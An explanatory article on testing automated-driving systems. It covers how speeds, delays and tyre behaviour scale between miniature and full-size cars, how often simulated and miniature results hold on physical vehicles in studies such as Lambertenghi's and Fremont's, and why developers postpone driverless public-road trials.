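Besides matching the tyres, another way to choose an equivalent speed is Froude scaling, which keeps the ratio of inertial to gravitational forces the same for both cars. This ratio is U²/(gL), where U is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the car's length. Gravity is the same for both cars, so a full-size car N times as long as the model has to travel √N times as fast. A 1:10 model at 3 metres per second is therefore equivalent to a full-size car at about 9.5 metres per second.

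The table compares the options for a RoboRacer going round a bend with a radius of 3 metres, which represents a full-size bend with a radius of 30 metres. The miniature car's sideways acceleration is 3 metres per second squared.

| What the tester matches | Equivalent full-size speed | Full-size sideways acceleration | What a 50 ms delay on the model represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths, with time unchanged | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 30 m/s² | 50 ms |
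| Gravity and inertia (Froude) | 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) | 3 m/s² | 158 ms |
| Cornering stiffness | 12.6 m/s (45 km/h) | 5.3 m/s² | 119 ms |

No ordinary car could take the bend at 30 metres per second, because its tyres can provide only about 8 metres per second squared of acceleration on dry asphalt. Braking has the same problem. If the model brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 56 centimetres, which represents 5.6 metres at full size. A full-size car braking at the same rate stops in 5.6 metres from 9.5 metres per second, but needs 56 metres from 30. A tester who described the model's speed as 108 km/h (30 metres per second) would underestimate the stopping distance by a factor of ten.

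Multiplying distances by the scale factor is still useful where forces don't matter. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) uses a laboratory floor of 7 by 3 metres to represent a virtual scene ten times as long and wide. This preserves the cars' positions and arrival times, which may be enough to test a rule about who goes first at a junction.

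A model could satisfy both the Froude and cornering-stiffness conditions, but only with the right tyres. The RoboRacer's tyres would need to be about 1.75 times as stiff. Both methods would then give an equivalent speed of 9.5 metres per second.

Tyres can greatly change the equivalent speed. In 1999 experiments, Brennan and Alleyne ran a model car on a treadmill. Its wheelbase was almost the same as a RoboRacer's, about 33 centimetres, but its tyres were softer for its weight. As a result, about 3 metres per second corresponded to 23.8 metres per second (86 km/h) on the road. With weights added to correct its inertia, the car's dimensionless groups came close to the average for four mid-size cars. The bicycle model then predicted that a disturbance would fade at 4.8 per second on the miniature car and 4.6 per second on the full-size cars.

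Lowering tyre stiffness has the same effect on the groups as raising speed, and halving it is equivalent to driving 41% faster. A tester without room for high speeds can therefore fit softer tyres. This works only while tyre force rises in proportion to the tyre's angle, which Brennan says holds at accelerations below about 0.3 g (3 metres per second squared). By that standard, the full-size car in the table's cornering-stiffness row is outside the range where the bicycle model is reliable.

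### Delays have to scale too

The effect of a delay depends on how far the car travels during it, relative to the car's size. If a full-size car takes longer than the model to cover its own wheelbase, it can tolerate proportionally longer delays. Under Froude scaling, it takes √10 (about 3.16) times as long as a 1:10 model, so a controller that works with a 50-millisecond delay on the model should work with a 158-millisecond delay on the full-size car, provided that everything else matches.

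DART, the 1:10 car from Delft, had a steering lag of about 150 milliseconds. Under Froude scaling, this is equivalent to almost half a second on a full-size car. A steering controller that fails on DART might therefore work on a full-size car with the same 150-millisecond lag.

Brennan extends the rule to every moving part, so the frequency of a suspension or steering motor, multiplied by L/U, has to be the same on both vehicles. Most steering motors in the research literature can follow commands at up to 3 to 5 hertz, so a Froude-scaled 1:10 model would need one that can follow them at about 9 to 16 hertz. The rule also applies between full-size cars. Brennan points out that a 4-hertz steering motor might be fast enough for a large Buick but too slow for a small Ford Focus, whose chassis responds faster.

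### Tyres, suspension and weight

Even if a model car has the right cornering stiffness, its tyres may lose grip differently. In *Dimensionless Analysis of Tire Characteristics for Vehicle Dynamics Studies* (2004), Alleyne and Polley tested air-filled model aircraft wheels, 11 to 15 centimetres in diameter, on a treadmill. As on a full-size tyre, the sideways force rose in proportion to the slip angle at first and then levelled off. But the small tyres had taller, more flexible sidewalls and were less stiff relative to their maximum grip. The two sizes had nearly the same range of values only after the researchers corrected for sidewall height and grip.

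That result supports using carefully chosen air-filled tyres, which many model cars don't have. Lyons and colleagues note that small cars like DART lack pressurised tyres and weigh a hundred to a thousand times less than full-size cars, so engineers can't simply reuse full-size vehicle models and typical parameter values for them. The weight difference matters when tyre stiffness doesn't change in proportion, which is often the case. *Scaled vehicle system dynamics and control* describes tests of anti-lock braking, which works at the limit of grip, on a 1:5 vehicle and stresses that the vehicle's tyres must interact with the surface as full-size tyres do.

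Hard braking also shifts weight from the rear wheels to the front, by a fraction that depends on the height of the centre of gravity divided by the wheelbase. The RoboRacer's ratio is 0.22, close to the average of 0.21 for ordinary cars. Braking at 8 metres per second squared therefore shifts about 18% of its weight forward, compared with 17% for a full-size car. How quickly the weight shifts depends on the suspension. Betz and colleagues point out that the RoboRacer has springs and dampers like a real car. These also have to be proportionally faster. If a full-size car's body bounces 1.5 times a second, the body of a Froude-scaled 1:10 model should bounce 4.7 times a second.

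Tests in which a vehicle leans or tips over require matching more dimensionless groups, including the track width divided by the wheelbase and those for the moments of inertia in leaning and pitching. A model suits rollover tests because nobody is at risk inside it. Travis, Whitehead and colleagues, in *Using Scaled Vehicles to Investigate the Influence of Various Properties on Rollover*, drove a model fitted with GPS and motion sensors on a test track, then used a simulation to compare it with passenger vehicles.

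A full-size car and its driving conditions also change over time. Mokhtarian and colleagues list varying loads, worn tyres, different suspension settings, slopes and standing water among the conditions that model cars rarely reproduce. Four passengers and their luggage might add a fifth to a car's mass and move its centre of gravity, so a model car matched to the empty car would no longer match it once loaded.

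### Sensors, computers and people

Viewing angles stay the same when sizes and distances shrink by the same factor, so a 17-centimetre figurine 1.5 metres from a camera covers as many pixels as a 1.7-metre person 15 metres away. If the whole street is built at the same one-tenth scale, a camera 15 centimetres above the road has the same view as one at 1.5 metres on a full-size car.

Distances are harder to scale up. On a 1:10 car, a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres represents one with a range of 50 metres, and an error of 3 centimetres represents one of 30. Light and weather don't shrink with the car, so a 2-millimetre raindrop in front of its camera is like a 2-centimetre drop in front of a full-size car's camera. A printed road also has none of the glare, cracks or faded paint of an old street. Mokhtarian and colleagues warn that software developed under controlled light with clear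 markings has to adapt to snow, rain and worn lines.

Differences in computing can keep a result from applying to a full-size car. Under Froude scaling, a planner that runs 10 times a second on a full-size car has to run 32 times a second on a 1:10 miniature, which has less room and power for a computer. A tester may have to simplify the software to keep up, and the miniature then runs different software from the full-size car. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a 1:5 off-road vehicle, adopts the design principle that a more accurate model of the vehicle helps only if the computer can still sense and replan fast enough. A full-size car may have more computing power, but Klüner and colleagues note that it spreads the work over several controllers and data networks, each of which can add delays that the miniature did not have.

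Human reaction times don't shrink with the car. Several testbeds let a person drive a miniature car with a steering wheel and pedals while watching video from its camera. Under Froude scaling, a driver who takes one second to react is equivalent to one who takes 3.2 seconds on the road. A tester can avoid this by scaling lengths but not time, but then the model's braking and cornering are wrong unless it drives very gently. In either case, the driver knows that a crash will hurt nobody, and so may take risks they would avoid in traffic.

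### Has anyone run the same software at both sizes?

Very few published studies compare the same algorithm on miniature and full-size vehicles. Kern, Tolksdorf and Birkner (2025), in *Comparison of Localization Algorithms between Reduced-Scale and Real-Sized Vehicles*, come closest. They tested three programs that estimate a vehicle's movement from camera images, in most cases with help from a motion sensor. They drove a 1:5 model of a Tesla Model S around an indoor test hall, recorded its sensor data and ran the programs on the recording. They also ran the programs on public recordings from full-size cars, using the same type of computer.

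OpenVINS did best both on the model and on the recordings from full-size cars in and around Korean cities, but the sizes of the errors did not carry over. On the model's route, the average position error was 0.37 metres for OpenVINS, 0.50 for RTAB-Map and 2.96 for VINS-Fusion. The gap between OpenVINS and RTAB-Map was only slightly larger than the 10-centimetre accuracy of the hall's positioning system. On a score that combines position and direction errors, OpenVINS's error was 0.49 on the model and 20.4 on the full-size recordings, while RTAB-Map's was 0.57 and 111.

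Vehicle size probably explains little of that difference. The full-size cars drove much longer routes, on which errors accumulate, and used different cameras in different surroundings. Kern and colleagues conclude that model cars are suitable for testing localization because they found only minor differences in estimates of movement and no significant differences in estimates of rotation. Their data show that the programs work on a model car, but isolating the effect of size would require driving both vehicles along comparable routes with matched sensors.

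The study also shows how easily an equivalent speed can mislead. Kern and colleagues describe the model's top speed of 1.7 metres per second as representing 30 km/h, five times its actual speed. For a camera, that would be right if the surroundings were also built at one-fifth scale. In a hall with ordinary concrete barriers, the scenery moves past the camera at the model's actual speed, 6 km/h.

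*Scalable Supervisory Architecture for Autonomous Race Cars* (2024) reports using essentially the same driving software on a physical 1:10 car and a simulated full-size race car. The team's lap times were at the median in both competitions. This shows that the software could be moved between platforms, but not that the 1:10 car predicted how a physical full-size car would handle. The team planned to race a physical full-size car next.

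The treadmill experiments have a similar gap. *Robust Scalable Vehicle Control via Non-Dimensional Vehicle Dynamics* (Brennan and Alleyne, 2000) collected data on 44 production vehicles, with data for 34 of them coming from simulation studies, and designed one steering controller for the whole range. The study tested the controller on a miniature car at 1.95 metres per second, equivalent to 15 metres per second on the road, and the car responded within the predicted limits. It did not test the controller on a full-size car. Well-established physics supports the prediction that the controller would work on one, but only within the limits of the bicycle model.

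### Sorting the claims

With so few direct comparisons, a tester has to judge most results by asking what they depend on.

| Claim from a miniature test | How well it transfers | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination rules and message protocols work | Best | Timing relative to car size, and achievable acceleration |
| A steering controller is stable in gentle driving | Well | The five groups, and delays |
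| A controller works near the limit of grip | Only with careful matching | Also tyre behaviour, weight transfer and suspension |
| One localization program is better than another | Uncertain | Sensors, route and surroundings |
| The software recognises pedestrians | Hardly at all | Appearance, light, weather and sensors |
| The vehicle has a low crash rate | Hardly at all | Everything, including traffic and human behaviour |

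Coordination transfers best because much of it is logic. A faulty priority rule that leaves two cars waiting for each other forever will do so at any size. Timing still needs to be checked, because a full-size car can travel more of its own length between messages. At their top speed of 0.5 metres per second, KAIST's 1:15 CIVAT cars moved 5 centimetres between messages, a sixth of their length. With the same message rate, a 4.5-metre car also moves a sixth of its length at 27 km/h, but at 50 km/h it moves nearly a third, so its last reported position is further out of date.

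The model must also avoid manoeuvres that a full-size car can't perform. If lengths are multiplied by 15 and time is unchanged, accelerations are also multiplied by 15. A full-size car can brake at about 8 metres per second squared, so the model should brake at no more than 0.53. At that rate, it would take about 23 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres per second. A coordination rule that prevents collisions only because the models can stop in 5 centimetres may fail on a road. The network may also lose more messages at a 90-metre junction where buildings and lorries are in the way.

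A general finding can also transfer better than the exact size of an effect. In Delaware's model roundabout, noise in training helped a policy tolerate physical imperfections, and this probably applies to full-size cars too. There is little reason to expect the same 5% reduction in travel time on a real road.

Crash rates are the hardest result to transfer because they depend on perception, grip and other people's behaviour together. If model cars crossed a junction 10,000 times without a collision, their collision rate would be below about 3 in 10,000 crossings with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure bound. That bound applies only to those cars in that laboratory, and no dimensionless group converts it into a rate for a city street. The harm from a collision doesn't transfer either. A RoboRacer at 3 metres per second has about 17 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,670-kilogram car at the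 Froude-equivalent speed has about 75,000.

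## How often do simulated results hold on a physical vehicle?

The same test can give different results in a simulator and on a physical vehicle. A pass in simulation followed by a failure on the vehicle gives engineers false confidence, and the reverse is a false alarm. False confidence is usually more dangerous, because engineers rarely look for a fault after a pass.

Either error can look large or small depending on what it is divided by. Suppose a car passes 900 of 1,000 tests in simulation, and the physical car fails 45 of those 900. Then 5% of the passes were wrong, which is the figure for deciding whether to trust a pass. But if the physical car also fails 45 of the other 100 tests, it has failed 90 in total, and the simulator missed 50% of those failures. This second figure is the one for judging how well the simulator finds faults.

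### One miniature car, four test methods

In their 2025 experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested driving systems on matched courses using four methods: software-in-the-loop (SiL), vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL), mixed reality and physical driving. The car was a Donkey Car, a small open-source model. The simulator contained a digital twin (a virtual copy of the car, its sensors and the track). One driving system, the end-to-end Dave-2, had learned to steer from camera images of the physical track. Another, a modular system, grouped nearby points from the depth sensor into obstacles and planned a path around them.

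The easy course had two obstacles in clear view on straight sections. The harder one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, with a new track, a different floor colour and a busier background. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit something or left the track.

| Course and system | Physical | SiL | ViL | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
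| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, SiL gave misleading results for both systems. It raised a false alarm about the end-to-end system, which left the simulated track every time it tried to avoid the obstacles. The modular system completed all eight simulated runs, but on the physical vehicle it left the track twice and hit an obstacle twice.

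In the new room, SiL gave false confidence in the end-to-end system. The same network and simulator therefore produced both kinds of error, so a developer couldn't correct the results by assuming that the simulator was always too hard or always too easy.

The camera images probably explain much of this. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. Dave-2 was trained only on real images, so the simulated ones differed from its training data. The real background in the new room differed from that data too, and the researchers think the simulator's plainer version hid that difficulty. This does not explain why Dave-2 could drive on simulated images there but not on the original track. The new track may have been easier, since it had only two curves and the original had seven.

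### Tracing the modular system's failures

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the exact position of each obstacle. The physical car then completed all eight runs of the harder course, as the simulated car did. The failures evidently came from perception, which struggled with obstacles that appeared late. In simulation, the depth sensor supplied cleaner data.

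The simulated and physical paths also became more alike when exact obstacle positions replaced perception. The Fréchet distance between the SiL and physical paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk all of one path and a dog all of the other, with neither turning back.

That close match is surprising, because the digital twin moved quite differently from the physical car. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled 30% further. The radius of its left turns was 45% too small, though its right turns were much closer, perhaps because the twin had been calibrated on them. In ordinary driving, however, the controller keeps comparing the car's position with the planned path and corrects errors as they build up, which doesn't happen in a test that replays fixed commands.

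ViL removed nearly all of the error in motion because the physical car did the moving. But Dave-2 still failed all five ViL runs on the harder course because it received simulated images. For this car and this course, errors in sensing mattered more than errors in motion. Errors in motion could matter more near the limit of grip, where a controller has little room to correct them.

### How strong is this evidence?

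Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if two set-ups had the same failure rate. For Dave-2 on the harder course, 0 failures in 5 runs against 5 in 5 gives a probability of 0.008, so the false alarm is well established. Neither case of false confidence reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. The modular system's 4 failures in 8 runs against 0 in 8 gives about 0.08, and Dave-2's 3 in 3 against 0 in 3 in the new room gives 0.10. The comparison with exact obstacle positions also misses the threshold, with four failures in eight runs against none.

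The perfect agreement between mixed reality and physical driving is partly luck. Four failures in eight runs are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, and two identical set-ups that each failed half the time would fail the same number of times in eight runs only about one time in five. Stronger evidence is that mixed reality matched the physical result in all six rows and that the modular system hit an obstacle at the same place under both methods. Some of this agreement comes from the design, because most of each mixed-reality image was a real image of the same room.

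The probability of 0.08 is approximate because the total of eight runs was not fixed in advance. The researchers drove the physical car at least five times and continued until it had succeeded at least four times, then gave the other methods the same number of runs. All eight runs went past the same two obstacles, so they measure that one situation better but provide little evidence about other courses.

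The study's "real-world" tests used a miniature car indoors, with its driving software running on a workstation. The simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have made the disagreement larger. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, though to a different degree, with industrial simulators and full-size cars. That expectation is reasonable, but their experiments did not test it.

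### Blurred, darkened and foggy images

An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), covered many more conditions. It tested three lane-keeping networks on a 1:16 scale Donkey Car and its digital twin, using an 11-metre track with no obstacles. While the car drove, software altered its camera images with 19 effects, each at five strengths, which made 285 pairs of one-lap tests across the three networks. The laps completed without leaving the track, grouped by type of effect, show where the simulator was too easy.

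| Effect on the images | Pairs of tests | Passed in simulation | Passed physically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Fog, frost, snow or rain | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The physical car did much worse than the simulated one with artificial lighting effects, and somewhat worse with artificial blur. A physical room already has uneven light and a moving camera blurs its images, so the artificial effects added to the real ones. With the other effects, the physical car did slightly better than the simulated one.

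Stocco and colleagues also scored how badly each run failed. The scores matched in 58% of pairs, were worse on the physical car in 27% and were worse in simulation in 15%. They followed up 86 tests that passed in simulation, and 25 of these failed on the physical car, a false-confidence rate of 29%. The totals imply that the physical car passed about one in ten of the roughly 200 tests that failed in simulation. Nearly 90% of the physical failures also occurred in simulation, because most of the effects were severe enough to make the networks fail in both. That share could be very different with milder tests.

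The result reversed for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network err. In 36 pairs of tests, the attack was more harmful in simulation 16 times and never more harmful on the physical vehicle. Stocco and colleagues suggest that clean simulated images are easier to manipulate because their pixels are more predictable. They conclude that developers can test such attacks in simulation alone, but 36 pairs of tests with one kind of attack are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

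Comparing only steering angles would also have made the simulator look accurate. On unaltered images, every network drove 50 laps without leaving the track, and the simulated and physical steering angles were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed significantly.

The experiment's percentages are hard to interpret for two reasons. The researchers trained separate networks for the simulator and the physical car, so some disagreements may come from the training. They also ran each test only once in simulation and once on the physical car, so a car that fails a test half the time could pass one run and fail the other even if the simulator were perfect. The 2025 experiments avoided both problems by using the same driving systems throughout and repeating the runs, though they covered far fewer test conditions.

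### A full-size car and a hesitant pedestrian

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison with a full-size Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source ADS. It turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. On the track, a dummy on a motorised platform played the pedestrian.

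The researchers first built a digital twin of the site and simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A test counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead could be less than half a metre from the bumper in a test that counted as safe. About 2% of the simulated tests were unsafe.

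They then chose seven versions to stage on the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe ones, and two comfortably safe.

| Simulated verdict | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, first case | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe, second case | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginally safe, first case | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
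| Marginally safe, second case | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginally safe, third case | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Comfortably safe, first case | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Comfortably safe, second case | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs (62.5%) based on unsafe simulations were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs (93.3%) based on safe simulations were safe. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 24% to 91% for the first figure and 68% to nearly 100% for the second.

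Simulation was useful for choosing track tests. Only one in 50 simulated versions was unsafe, so a team that picked versions at random could have spent days on the track without seeing a failure. The researchers instead staged the versions that had failed in simulation, and five of the eight runs were unsafe.

Even with a 93.3% match, simulation could miss many unsafe cases. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,270 simulated passes had been unsafe on the track, simulation would have missed about 85 unsafe versions, compared with about 16 that it correctly flagged. The true number missed is probably much lower, because 10 of the 15 runs came from marginal cases, including the one unsafe run. But five runs of comfortably safe cases are too few to estimate how much lower. The unsafe cases weren't a random sample either, because another group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late,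 was hard to stage with the available equipment.

The physical results also varied a great deal. In the second marginal case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. A single track run is therefore a poor standard for judging a simulator. In the first unsafe case, two runs confirmed the simulation and two contradicted it.

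To separate staging errors from simulator errors, Fremont and colleagues measured what happened in four track runs and re-simulated each one five times using those measurements. The simulated paths still differed from the track paths about 3.5 to 6.5 times as much as they did from each other. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the model handled a slight uphill slope badly.

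The researchers replayed the six unsafe runs and attributed one to perception, one to prediction and four to planning. In the planning failures, the car kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. The perception failure, in which the car lost sight of the dummy for at least a second, caused the collision. Planning was thus the main weakness here, whereas perception was the main weakness of the modular system on the miniature car.

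### More recent work on full-size cars

The Lincoln ran software from January 2019, and both simulators and driving systems have changed a lot since. Recent studies on physical cars often compare measurements rather than verdicts. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a learned controller for stunt driving. The researchers used simulation to find a safe set of conditions, performed the manoeuvre in a car fitted with a steering robot, and compared the measurements with 98 simulated runs.

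The simulated and physical cars made the same rotation, but the simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll contradicted each other, because a physical car that corners harder also leans more. The researchers found this only by comparing the two sets of data, since neither looked wrong alone. A developer could therefore trust the simulator for the shape of the manoeuvre but not for how close the car came to tipping over.

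Engineers in industry report similar problems. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of practitioners at several companies, found that evidence from simulation does not always carry over reliably to the vehicle. Participants mentioned reflections, shadows and sensor behaviour that are expensive to reproduce. One added that a neural network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on the car's computer. The simulator and the car then run slightly different driving systems, so their results could differ even if the street were simulated perfectly.

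### When two simulators disagree

A developer without a physical car could check one simulator against another. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* with two commercial products, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with a straight street and one pedestrian crossing from the right, and ran the same evolutionary search for dangerous situations in both simulators.

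The search worked in both simulators, but it found different weaknesses in the system. The only consistent finding was that the system was likely to miss pedestrians when the car was travelling faster than 72 km/h. The same situations led to different safety violations in the two simulators, and the cars and pedestrians moved differently. A developer who used only one simulator might have redesigned the system to fix a weakness that the other didn't show.

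Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators, but their study included no physical car, so it can't show which simulator, if either, was right. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines the results of two simulators and prioritizes failures on which they agree. The combination predicted the failures of a lane-keeping system better than either simulator alone, but those failures occurred in a third simulation, the digital twin of a miniature car.

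Suppose each of two simulators wrongly passes 10% of the tests that a physical car would fail. If their errors are independent, only 1% of those tests will wrongly pass in both. If both use the same overly clean sensor model, they may wrongly pass the same 10%, in which case the second simulator catches none of the first one's errors.

### Rankings that reverse

Developers also use simulation to choose between versions of a system. This seems less demanding than predicting a verdict when simulation errors affect every version equally, because the order of the versions doesn't change. But errors often favour one version over another. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) uses the term "performance flip" for cases where the controller that ranks first in simulation does worse than its rivals on the physical car.

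Suppose one racing controller brakes very late and another leaves a margin. In a simulator with constant grip and no delays, the late braker wins. On a physical track, dust reduces grip and the computer occasionally takes 50 milliseconds longer to respond. At 10 metres per second, that delay carries the car another half a metre before it brakes, and the late braker misses the bend. Maghsoumi and Fallah stress that rare long delays can matter more than the average delay, and that performance near the limit tends to collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually.

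Selecting the best of many versions in simulation makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 controllers are equally fast on the physical track, and the simulator adds random errors to their lap times with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The controller that is fastest in simulation will, on average, look nearly 0.6 seconds faster than it is, because its error reduced its lap time the most. Automatic training can go further and produce controllers that exploit the simulator's errors.

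Maghsoumi and Fallah describe performance flips as recurrent in racing but do not measure how often they happen. The 2025 experiments contain a possible example outside racing. On the harder course in SiL, the modular system had no failures in eight runs, while Dave-2 failed all five of its runs. On the physical car, Dave-2 had no failures and the modular system failed half its runs. The physical difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10), but a developer choosing from the SiL results would have picked the system that did worse on the car.

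### Why more realistic images may not help

Most research on the reality gap, the difference between simulated and physical results, tries to reduce it. Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications for their October 2026 mapping study. Of the selected studies, 179 (76%) propose a way to narrow the gap, and 103 of those do not also aim to measure it. The remaining 56 studies only measure it.

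The measurements fall into four main families. The table counts the studies that use each one, and a study can use several.

| What the study compares | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| The driving system's behaviour, such as its path or speed | 96 |
| Vehicle motion, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies use more than one family. Of those, nine use at least three and three use all four. Eight studies report pass/fail or disengagement rates. Since 76 studies used full-size vehicles, a shortage of cars doesn't fully explain these low numbers. The counts reflect what researchers published and don't measure the quality of the work. Even a study that uses all four families may not show how an error in one leads to an error in another.

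An image error changes a test's verdict only if it changes what the driving system perceives, and that changes the car's behaviour enough to affect whether it passes. Suppose a better image lets the software detect a pedestrian a tenth of a second earlier at 40 km/h, so the car stops 1.1 metres sooner. The verdict is still a pass if the car was already stopping 2 metres short of the pedestrian, but it changes from a failure to a pass if the car was stopping 50 centimetres too late.

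Image-similarity scores can also give too little weight to small but important objects. A distant pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 high fills about 0.1% of a high-definition image, so a new rendering method could raise the average score by improving the road, sky and buildings while making the pedestrian harder to detect. And two pictures that look alike to a person can produce different responses inside a neural network.

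More realistic images can even make a simulator's verdicts less accurate, if they remove an error that was cancelling out another. For example, a physical car might detect a pedestrian 16 metres away but need 17 metres to stop, so it hits them. In the simulator, dull images delay detection until 14 metres, but the brakes are too strong and the car needs only 15 metres to stop. It hits the pedestrian there too, so the verdicts agree. If an engineer then corrects the images but not the brakes, the simulated car detects the pedestrian at 16 metres, stops in 15 and passes a test that the physical car fails.

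Image quality still matters. Mixed reality brought Dave-2's images much closer to real ones, and the verdicts then matched the physical results. The matching verdicts, rather than the similarity score, are the evidence for that improvement.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that pair simulated and physical runs, report all four combinations of pass and failure, and separate routine tests from those near the pass mark. By the zero-failure bound, such a benchmark would need about 300 physical runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes fail physically. Fremont and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes for each run, so 300 runs would take 50 to 75 hours of track time. The result would apply only to the kinds of situation sampled and to that version of the car and the simulator.

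## Why is public-road testing usually left until late?

A system that passes a test in simulation can fail it on the physical vehicle, so developers have to test physical vehicles before they carry passengers, and some of those tests will go wrong. A car that fails to stop on a closed track knocks over a dummy, but on a public road it can kill someone. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed to stop and killed a woman who was crossing the road.

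Many developers start driving on public roads early with a person at the wheel, partly to collect data, but they postpone trials in traffic with nobody on board to take over.

### The argument for waiting

The case for postponing rests on six premises:

1. Early driving software fails often.
2. On a public road, its failures endanger people who haven't agreed to take part in a test.
3. Every mile costs money for a vehicle and, at first, for someone to supervise it.
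4. Nobody can replay traffic to check whether a fix works.
5. Dangerous situations are rare, so most miles test very little.
6. A change to the software can make earlier results out of date.

If these points hold, a developer should find as many faults as possible in simulation and on tracks, and test on public roads only for the faults those methods can't reveal.

After the Tempe crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined Uber's early automated driving system. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes software that could recognise pedestrians but was not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also worried that the software would brake hard for hazards that didn't exist, so it programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. The NTSB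 regards errors and limitations as normal in a system under development, but this one was already driving on city streets at up to 45 mph.

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and the people in those vehicles had not agreed to take part in the testing. A software fault can also affect more cars than a learner driver's bad habit, because it is present in every car that runs the same version rather than just one. This weakens the argument that early testing is acceptable because the public already accepts the risk of learners practising in traffic.

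Road testing is expensive to staff. In Tempe, Uber kept 40 test cars and employed 254 vehicle operators, more than six per car. At an assumed $40 an hour for full-time work, they would cost about $20 million a year, or half a million dollars per car. At that wage and an average speed of 25 mph, one safety driver adds $1.60 to the cost of each mile. Computing time for a simulated mile costs about 4 cents at the rental price assumed earlier.

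Track tests are expensive too, even for a developer that doesn't have to build a site like Michigan's $10 million Mcity. Fremont and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes for each run of their pedestrian test, so a crew of three would cost $20 to $30 per run, before any charge for the track. But every run includes a pedestrian. On the road, if a pedestrian steps out at one parked van in 10,000, as in the earlier example, and a car passes 20 vans per mile, the car would encounter one such pedestrian every 500 miles on average, at a cost of $800 in wages.

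Engineers can't replay traffic, which matters most after a failure. If a car brakes too late for a pedestrian and engineers change the software, the pedestrian won't be there on the next drive, so passing the same spot without incident doesn't show whether the fix worked. Even on a track, Fremont and colleagues got widely varying results from runs of the same test. In traffic, engineers don't control the other road users at all.

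The stretch of road where the Tempe crash happened shows how rare dangerous events can be. About 16,800 vehicles a day used its northbound lanes, and its crash history listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years. If traffic was steady, vehicles passed about 60 million times in that period. Rare events still happen, as on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). By then, the company's cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver.

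A 2025 update to Waymo's software supports the last premise, because it introduced a new fault that caused the cars to drive past stopped school buses.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Cost matters more to a start-up than to Waymo, which can afford to drive millions of miles a week. Dangerous situations are rare on public roads, which is a reason to stage them elsewhere, but a developer can stage only the dangers that someone has thought of. The risk to other people is harder to argue against, and it applies to every developer, whatever their budget.

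### From the track to public service

Physical testing typically starts on a proving ground, such as Mcity, K-City in South Korea or AstaZero in Sweden, where testers can close streets and junctions to other traffic. The developer then tests on public roads, first with a safety driver and then without one, before carrying passengers or freight commercially.

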